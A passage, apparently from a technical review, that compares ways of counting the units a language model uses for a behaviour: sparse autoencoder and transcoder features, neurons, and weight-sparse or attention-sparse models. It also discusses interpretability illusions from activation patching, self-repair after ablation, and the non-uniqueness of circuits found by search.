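Over-splitting raises a count more when the same features must be used for every sentence. If the subsets do not overlap, only one of the ten features is active on any given sentence, so an edit chosen for that sentence has to remove only that one. A single set that works on every sentence must include all ten. The per-sentence search of Makelov and colleagues can therefore leave over-splitting out of the count, whereas a shared order like the one Cunningham and colleagues used would count it in full.

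### Matching the supervised features

The gap between SAEs and supervised features narrowed within months. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), a workshop paper by the lead researcher of the first study, repeated the editing test more systematically and found that SAE features could perform on par with the supervised ones. It reports that TopK SAEs, one of the two best designs, "can almost match" supervised features in edit quality.

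The change came partly from which SAEs Makelov tested. The first study used standard SAEs with a sparsity penalty and picked one for each location by weighing the number of active features against how much of the logit difference its reconstructions preserved. Neither criterion directly measures how well an SAE works for editing. Makelov instead used a rule that takes little compute to pick SAEs that work well for editing. He also added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active.

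The 2025 version of the joint study includes this comparison, with the same training schedule for all three designs. Each edit could change only two features, as in the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues report that standard SAEs remained markedly worse than supervised features, while gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive. Allowing edits to change more features in the standard SAEs helped only marginally. Better training and selection were therefore not enough without the newer designs.

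A plausible reason is that the sparsity penalty makes coefficients too small, so an edit leaves some of "Bob" behind and adds too little of "Vanessa". TopK SAEs avoid this error.

The comparison gives the SAEs some advantages. When the search chooses the features, an SAE can use different ones for "Bob" in different sentences, while the supervised dictionary always uses the same one. The SAEs did less well when Makelov and colleagues chose features by their $F_1$ scores. The TopK SAEs in this test also had exactly three active features per activation, to match the supervised dictionary. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know the right number in advance.

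The successful SAEs were trained on IOI sentences. The web-text SAEs in the 2025 version were standard ones, and they did even worse than the standard SAEs trained on IOI sentences. It is therefore unclear whether two features from a gated or TopK SAE trained on general text would be enough to change a name in GPT-2 Small.

Two smaller tests in the same paper support different conclusions. One used sentences about the years of a war, which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. With standard SAEs trained on such sentences, exchanging two features in seven heads produced the same prediction as copying in the true activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% when nothing was edited.

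The other test used a four-layer model trained on short children's stories, and TopK SAEs trained on the same stories instead of on task sentences. The prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport and ends with "really loved both", so the model can continue with either. Makelov and colleagues changed the animal in the residual stream at "both", then checked whether the new animal scored highest among the six in their dataset. It did 77.1% of the time when they copied in the whole target activation and 73% of the time with a supervised edit. Edits that changed two to eight SAE features succeeded less often than the supervised edit. Of their tests, this one is closest to the experiment on Pythia-410M, since it also patches the residual stream with a dictionary trained on general data.

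## Sparse features compared with neurons

The experiments on names compared dictionary features with principal components and with features built from labelled sentences, but not with neurons. Using neurons requires no further training and leaves no reconstruction error. If a behaviour can be localised to as few neurons as dictionary features, there is less reason to train a dictionary.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

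Marks and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 and found a large advantage for dictionary features. They tested subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural subject:

| Sentence type | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
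| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

A counterfactual sentence changes the subject's number, for instance from "The parents" to "The parent", which swaps the right and wrong verbs. In the last two types, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so the model has to keep track of which noun is the subject.

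Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients and kept the features whose effect was above a threshold. They then set everything else to its average and measured faithfulness on held-out sentences. They lowered the threshold to get larger circuits, plotted faithfulness against circuit size, and repeated the procedure with neurons.

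Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. Eliminating the model's performance also took fewer features than neurons, with only a few features needed compared with hundreds of neurons.

However, the count of 100 includes error nodes, each of which is a whole vector. The circuits did worse without these nodes, especially without those of the residual stream. The ratio between the two counts therefore does not measure how many neurons one feature is equivalent to.

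The average over sentence types also hides some weaker results. For agreement across a relative clause, a circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Marks and colleagues had set a high threshold to keep this circuit small enough to inspect by hand, but a circuit that people can read may account for only a small part of the behaviour. The circuit still suggested a plausible mechanism, in which some features detect the number of the subject, others detect the boundary of the clause, and others promote singular or plural verbs.

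The comparison also depends on which numbers count as neurons, a word that Marks and colleagues used loosely.

### A different choice of neuron

Arora and colleagues challenged the result in 2026, using the same four sentence types and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each type, they searched for circuits using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 held-out pairs. They compared MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream coordinates, as well as SAE features for the last three. The SAEs were public and had eight times as many features as dimensions. As in the earlier study, an SAE's error could enter the circuit as one node.

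They first used integrated gradients for every kind of unit. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, which they say earlier work usually used as the baseline. The model, sentences and search were the same, so the difference comes entirely from what they counted as a neuron.

One reason is that a single neuron can write to all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output, so a change in one activation may appear as thousands of small changes in the output. Arora and colleagues also found that the estimated effects of MLP activations were more spread out than those of MLP outputs, with more extreme values, so a search that picks the largest effects needs fewer activations than outputs. The highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly across the model.

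Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP. With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The final test ran the original model, so the result did not depend on RelP's linear approximation.

| Units | With integrated gradients | With RelP |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | About 100 times as many units as with MLP activations | More faithful circuits |
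| MLP activations | Somewhat more units than with SAE features | About 200 units for nearly perfect scores |
| SAE features of MLP outputs | Fewest units of the three | Slightly better circuits |

Most of the reduction came from measuring a different set of neurons, and a smaller part came from the better search. RelP did not improve circuits made of residual stream SAE features, so switching to a new method for both bases can still change how they compare.

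The evidence that RelP itself is needed is weaker. Arora and colleagues also tested it on the MIB benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs. In Llama 3.1, its average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.08, the same as for plain attribution patching. The version of integrated gradients they had used on neurons scored 0.16. Some of RelP's advantage on neurons may therefore come from being compared with a weak method.

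### How far the result extends

A circuit of 200 neurons contains less than 0.01% of the candidates. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and each neuron counts as a separate candidate at every token position. "The secretaries near the cars" has six tokens, including the marker at the start, which makes about 2.75 million candidates.

But the circuit covers only the MLPs, and the attention heads kept running throughout. To predict the verb at "cars", the model needs the number of the subject, "secretaries", and only attention can move that information between the two words. The 200 neurons therefore do not fully account for the behaviour. The IOI circuit is similarly incomplete, because it consists of 26 heads and leaves out the MLPs.

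Understanding how the neurons work together also means inspecting far more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can form up to about 500,000 pairs, and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

The neurons' advantage over other units was clearer when the search had no counterfactual sentences. In that case, Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's effect relative to zero instead of relative to its value in a second sentence. The circuits needed were considerably smaller with MLP activations than with the other units, including SAE features. This difference matters for behaviours where nobody knows in advance which two sentences to compare.

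They repeated the test with counterfactual pairs on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The activations came close to SAE features or remained competitive with them, a slightly weaker result than the equality reported for Llama. Widening the smaller model's SAE from about 16,000 to 65,000 features had little effect on circuit size.

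Arora and colleagues did not rerun the comparison on Pythia-70M, so it is unclear how much of that model's 1,500-neuron count was due to the choice of baseline. They suggest that newer designs may also make MLP activations sparser. The Llama and Gemma models have gated MLPs, in which each activation is the product of two values computed from the input, whereas Pythia's MLPs have no gate.

### Neurons for words and capitals

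A small circuit is more useful if someone can say what its units represent. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the circuit mostly contained middle-layer neurons that encode the noun's grammatical number. At "cars", it contained late-layer neurons that encode the number of the upcoming verb.

Some of these neurons had fairly clear meanings. One in layer 17 activated positively on plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, activated negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of the layer 19 neuron mentioned only one of these verb forms and was vague about the negative activations.

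Arora and colleagues also traced how an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to find the state, Texas, before it can produce the capital, Austin. They estimated each neuron's effect on the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons whose effect was at least 0.5% of this sum, leaving out 12 that appeared in every circuit. The resulting circuit had 257 neurons.

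The 257 neurons each contribute at least 0.5%, so their shares add up to at least 128% of the score. The total can exceed 100% because negative effects can offset positive ones and a contribution that passes through neurons in several layers counts in each layer. The count therefore depends on the 0.5% threshold and does not show that 257 neurons are enough to produce the answer.

Arora and colleagues selected 23 of these neurons by hand because their descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, which represented the concept of a capital, the concept of a state, Texas, Dallas, producing the name of a capital, and producing "Austin". Earlier work on dictionary features in another model had found the same six categories. The match is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues knew these categories when they chose the neurons.

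They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capital of a different state. One neuron in the group for producing a capital was especially influential. On most of 50 such questions, changing its activation could make the model rank the state above its capital.

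### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons perform as well as SAE features, trained dictionaries may partly duplicate neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined this possibility in 13 public sets of transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They first had to decide which direction a gated neuron responds to. Such a neuron takes two readings of its input $x$, which are $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. Its activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where the nonlinear function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged. At large positive $g$, the activation is therefore close to $gu$, and its gradient is

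$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the activation is about 9 and the neuron is most sensitive to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3, the activation is about −9, the neuron is most sensitive to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, and it writes in the opposite direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. Arora and colleagues count moving an activation from −9 to 9 as one patch, but this would change two of Shabalin and Piotrowski's units.

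A transcoder feature has a direction that it reads from the input and one that it writes to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a neuron feature if both directions closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. At two-thirds of the way through each model, using the lower threshold, they found:

| Model | Transcoder features that match a neuron | Share of all feature activations |
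|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |

Neuron features make up a minority of each dictionary, but they can make up most of the active features because they are active much more often than other features. Their share depends on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.7, they accounted for between 14% and 59% of the active features, averaged over the second half of each model. They were usually less common in early layers.

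Each match is only approximate. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. A transcoder may therefore separate one use of a neuron from its other uses, even when the feature and the neuron point in nearly the same directions.

### Which features are stable

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from an MLP. To test this, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and looked for features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 TopK features, 9,800 recurred, 7,600 of them neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, but only 10,500 of them were neuron features.

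The argument is weaker for JumpReLU transcoders. In those with about 262,000 features, 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 matched neurons, so most of the recurring features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what they are.

They also compared how transcoders and MLPs respond to small changes in the input. For each, they computed the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, then measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and about the same for its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features.

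This test is relevant to patching because a patch also changes the input of later MLPs. But it applies only to very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they did not test whether the same features predict the MLP's response to larger interventions.

A case study on addition compares the counts more directly. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for adding numbers. In the widest public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 features that write to the same part of the activation space. Removing the neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, while removing the features, about three times as many, lowered it to 30.6%. A smaller set of features might have the same effect.

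Shabalin and Piotrowski divided the 87 features into 63 that closely matched neurons and 24 that matched less well. Removing only the 63 left an accuracy of 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard the 24 as by-products of training. Yet removing both groups left accuracy 45 percentage points lower than removing only the 63, which suggests that the 24 can partly take over when the 63 are missing. Testing the two groups only separately would miss this.

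### Replacing MLPs with a few neurons

According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, reported in 2025, found that neurons did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions when a few active units replaced each MLP. This held across the whole trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units.

Arora and colleagues object that the comparison selected neurons by activation size rather than by estimated effect on the answer. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 but changes the relevant logit by only 0.1, while another has an activation of 2 and changes it by 3. Selecting by activation keeps the first neuron, although the second affects the answer much more.

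Shabalin and Piotrowski also selected neurons by activation, keeping only the 32, 64 or 128 with the largest activations at each token. On Gemma 3 4B, they confirmed that the neurons they kept did badly when used directly, with a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the MLP's output. Always predicting the average output would have given a smaller error.

They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output at each layer. For Gemma 3 4B, this map is a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, or about 6.6 million numbers. With this correction, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, but their reconstruction error remained higher. The researchers found the same pattern in other models.

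Adding a direct connection from the MLP's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error further, as did adding some extra terms for each active neuron, but neither change improved the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions. This reasonable conclusion supports judging a dictionary by its units' effects as well as its reconstruction error.

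The comparison is weaker evidence for neurons because their correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, which the test also measured. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no similar correction for the transcoders, which might also improve with a short period of such training. The neurons' advantage therefore depends on a learned map, whose millions of parameters are not included in the count of active units.

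Some transcoders also did better on the replacement score, a measure of how completely a circuit explains an answer. It estimates how much of the influence from the input to the output passes through the chosen units instead of error terms. On 30 prompts, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons with roughly 10 to 100 active units per token, but TopK transcoders did not. The advantage therefore depends on how researchers train the transcoders.

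### Where dictionaries still help

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how well single neurons and single transcoder features detect a concept. For each of 113 tasks, such as recognising a language or the sentiment of a text, they chose one neuron or one transcoder feature and measured how well it separated positive from negative examples. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Neurons matched or exceeded transcoder features in all eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons scored 0.856 on average and transcoder features scored 0.845.

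The result was different for specific word pairs, such as "social security". Across 1,500 pairs, transcoder features were better detectors than neurons, although neurons also scored highly. Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. A neuron can therefore help detect a phrase even when other text activates it more strongly.

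The advantage over neurons varied with the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes matched 21.7% of the pairs, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6%, and neurons matched 0.6%. In a Gemma 4 model that sends each token to a few of its 128 specialised MLPs, neurons in those MLPs matched 20.1%. More neurons may allow for more specific concepts, but the two models also differ in design.

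In a smaller example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", and three neurons with several meanings each were active in one layer. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded more specifically to red. Localising a behaviour that depends on distinguishing red from the neurons' other meanings could therefore require one transcoder feature but several neurons.

This may also explain why subject-verb agreement suits neurons. Grammatical number has two values and matters in a large share of English sentences, so neurons devoted to it would be useful to a model. A name such as "Vanessa" is much rarer and is one of many. If superposition mainly affects rare features, dictionaries might have a larger advantage on IOI than on agreement. The question remains open because none of these experiments patches both MLP activations and dictionary features from the Bob and Vanessa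 sentences in the same model.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Besides changing the units, researchers can lower a count by training the model to use fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point where they limited them.

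They built 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find a small set of units that reached a chosen level of accuracy with every other unit held at its average value over the training text. A unit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream.

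The main measure of circuit size was the number of connections, averaged over tasks. At any given loss on the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on general code. Because the two models predicted general code equally well, the smaller circuits are not simply a result of the sparse model being worse at it.

Part of the difference probably comes from counting connections, which are the nonzero weights between units in the circuit. If ten neurons in a dense model all read from the same ten coordinates, they have 100 connections. If each neuron in a sparse model reads from only two of those coordinates, there are 20 connections for the same number of units. The 16-fold reduction in connections therefore does not mean 16 times fewer units.

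Some circuits were still small in both units and connections. The one for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, another distinguished single from double marks, and an attention head copied this information to the end of the text. The circuit's four main components had only 41 connections to the whole model, so the circuit used almost a quarter of them.

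Other circuits were less self-contained. Gao and colleagues simplified a circuit for counting nested brackets to 7 units and 4 connections, but they merged some duplicate units by hand and left dozens of other neurons and attention channels out of their main explanation. The simplified circuit averages information about brackets over the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the whole model did fail on long lists.

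Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running these weight-sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser also makes the model worse at predicting text. Wider models improve the trade-off, but the researchers had not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think the method is unlikely to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

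Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed existing models at a much smaller cost in prediction loss. They kept the weights dense and reduced the number of token positions that each attention head reads from. Each link from one position to another receives a gate, which is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$. Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key, and $\sigma$ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. Further training solves

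$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\big[|A_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau,$$

where $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable prediction loss. When the loss is below this limit, training puts more pressure on the gates to close. When the loss rises above it, the pressure falls.

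They applied the method to GPT-2 and OLMo-7B:

| Model | Original loss | Target loss after training | Attention links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of their targets. An increase in loss from 2.25 to 2.29 raises perplexity by about 4%, and the OLMo model largely kept its performance on a range of other tests. The method therefore reduces performance slightly, and it requires another round of training.

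To count the components needed for a task, Draye and colleagues patched every component separately, ranked them by effect, and kept the highest-ranked ones while freezing the rest. The count was the smallest number of components that preserved at least 90% of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than the originals.

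These are the largest reductions, not averages. For each model, Draye and colleagues tried freezing components at zero and at their average values, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. The counts for the two models may therefore come from different freezing methods. For the main results, they also ranked components separately for each sentence, but rankings averaged over many versions of a task gave largely consistent results.

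## Whether a small count locates the behaviour

A small count shows that changing a few units is enough to change the output. It doesn't show that the model computes or stores the behaviour in those units, because a patch may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, and patching a different set of units may work just as well.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who later built the supervised dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, describe a way a single patch can mislead. Patching a direction changes the output only if the activation's component along it differs between the two runs and later layers respond when the activation moves along it. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction.

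Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the output score equals the second. The first coordinate differs between the runs, but no later layer uses it. The second is zero on every sentence. Let the base activation be (−2, 0) and the target activation (2, 0).

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
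| Second coordinate | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 2) | 2 |

The reading along the diagonal is $-\sqrt{2}$ in the base run and $\sqrt{2}$ in the target run, so the patch adds (2, 2) to the activation. The difference in the first coordinate therefore changes the second coordinate, which no natural sentence changes. A researcher would count one direction, even though copying the entire activation has no effect.

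MLP layers can contain many such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in indirect object identification (IOI). They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. DAS uses gradient descent to learn a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. They searched in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where the original circuit study had found no significant contribution from the MLP. For each patch, the table shows the average share of the logit difference removed and the share of prompts on which the model switched to the other name. Removing more than 100% of the logit difference reverses the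 model's preference.

| Patch at the final word in layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
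| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching all 3,072 activations slightly increased it. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also computed the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the learned stream direction was 0.78, and they found that the S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction. They therefore had evidence about which components write and read the signal, as well as about its effect on the output.

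They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Successful patching in an MLP is therefore poor evidence that training put the feature there. They expect such directions in every MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. Patching the stream itself is safer, because everything that reaches the final position from earlier layers has to pass through it.

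The experiment on Pythia-410M patched the residual stream, using dictionary directions learned by reconstructing activations rather than by searching for directions that change the output. An SAE is unlikely to learn a direction along which activations never vary, although the pair of tilted features described earlier is an exception.

### A dispute about the test

Some of the researchers who developed DAS objected to calling these directions illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard the directions as facts about distributed representations and argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations.

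They use a toy network built by Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the one that carries the signal, but patching along the diagonal of the first two units also works. With a base input of 1 and a target input of 5, this patch changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5.

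Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third unit by removing the part of its direction that does not affect the output. The patched output is then 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains, and the test would reject the supposedly correct direction.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1, as Wu and colleagues do when they patch with it. The same calculation leaves 40% of the effect for the diagonal. If one rescales the remaining part to length 1, as the ordinary patch formula requires, both directions keep the whole effect, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the drop larger. With or without rescaling, the test does not single out the diagonal in this network, which supports their broader point. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the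 roles of the two directions. Their case about GPT-2 Small also rests on other evidence, including the failure of the full MLP patch.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 Small. They interpret a switch rate of about 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS often reaches far higher rates elsewhere. A patch can halve the logit difference without changing the model's answer, for instance by lowering the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% when two names are possible. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. The disagreement matters less for a count, because the MLP direction does not qualify if the patched output has to come close to the target.

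The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got switch rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. When they searched the individual heads of layer 8, each head alone gave a rate of 0%, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. They conclude that the full signal depends on all the heads, so the single direction in the stream is a bottleneck for information that many components produced.

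### Backups and self-repair

Removing units can cause the opposite mistake, making important units look irrelevant, as happened when the backup name movers compensated for the regular ones. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they ablated any single MLP after the first, but failed the task when they ablated all of them together.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

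Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which on average made up for only part of the loss. The amount varied enormously between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the model's prediction. They consider it extremely difficult to summarise the amount in one number.

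Some of the compensation involves no backup component. The final layer normalisation divides the stream by a scaling factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the normalisation magnifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and nothing else responds, the correct logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

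where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because a 2% magnification of the existing logit adds 0.30. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. They had to cap the percentages for individual tokens between 0% and 100% to get a usable average.

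Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the largest contributor made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons contribute on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

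The effect on a count depends on the direction of patching. Suppose a main head contributes 3 points of logit difference, and a backup head contributes 2 points, but only when the main head's output is missing. In the corrupted run, neither head has the right name to copy.

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Clean | 3 |
| Clean, with the main head removed | 2 |
| Clean, with both heads removed | 0 |
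| Corrupted | 0 |
| Corrupted, with the main head restored | 3 |
| Corrupted, with the backup head restored | 0 |

Removal makes the main head appear to contribute 1 point instead of 3. Stopping the behaviour requires removing both the main head and a backup head that the unedited model does not use. Restoring the behaviour requires patching only the main head, because the backup was inactive in the clean run and has no useful values to copy. Counts based on removal are therefore likely to be too high, while counts based on patching values in avoid this particular error.

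A search that starts with all units and removes them can also pick the wrong one. If it allows a drop of slightly more than 1 point, it can remove the main head and must then keep the backup. The count is still one, but the remaining head is normally idle.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how self-repair affects circuit research. A search only involves deciding whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that underestimating them rarely changes the decision. They accept that borderline components may be misclassified. These errors matter more for a count, because borderline units largely determine its size, especially at a strict threshold. They also measured the direct effects of heads, so the size of self-repair for dictionary features is unknown. To reduce self-repair, they suggest freezing the normalisation factor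 during the intervention or avoiding zero ablation.

### Different sets that work equally well

In the earlier example with features A, B and C, patching A and C reached the goal, and so did patching B and C. Someone who found either pair would have the right count, but no good reason to call that pair the location of the behaviour.

Makou and colleagues studied how much a search's result can vary when the task stays the same. In their task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should predict the sixth word next. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and from a control sample in which common words appeared more often. For each of these five conditions, they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on each dataset with five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

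The table compares circuits from different datasets. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits from the same condition share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column is a circuit's accuracy on another dataset from the same condition, divided by its accuracy on its own dataset.

| Model | Connections kept | Overlap | Relative accuracy on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
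| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's data.

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest separate mechanisms for rare and common words. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions (the shared core) and added those found in only one. The added connections raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from, but achieved 0% accuracy without the shared core. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three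 conditions closed 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit.

The procedure can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the procedure found differences in both structure and function.

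The circuits are not fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on more frequent words, while circuits found on frequent words had only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger. The pattern did not recur on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. Their claim of equivalence is therefore strongest for circuits found on the same kind of input.

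Even a complete search may find more than one valid explanation. Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

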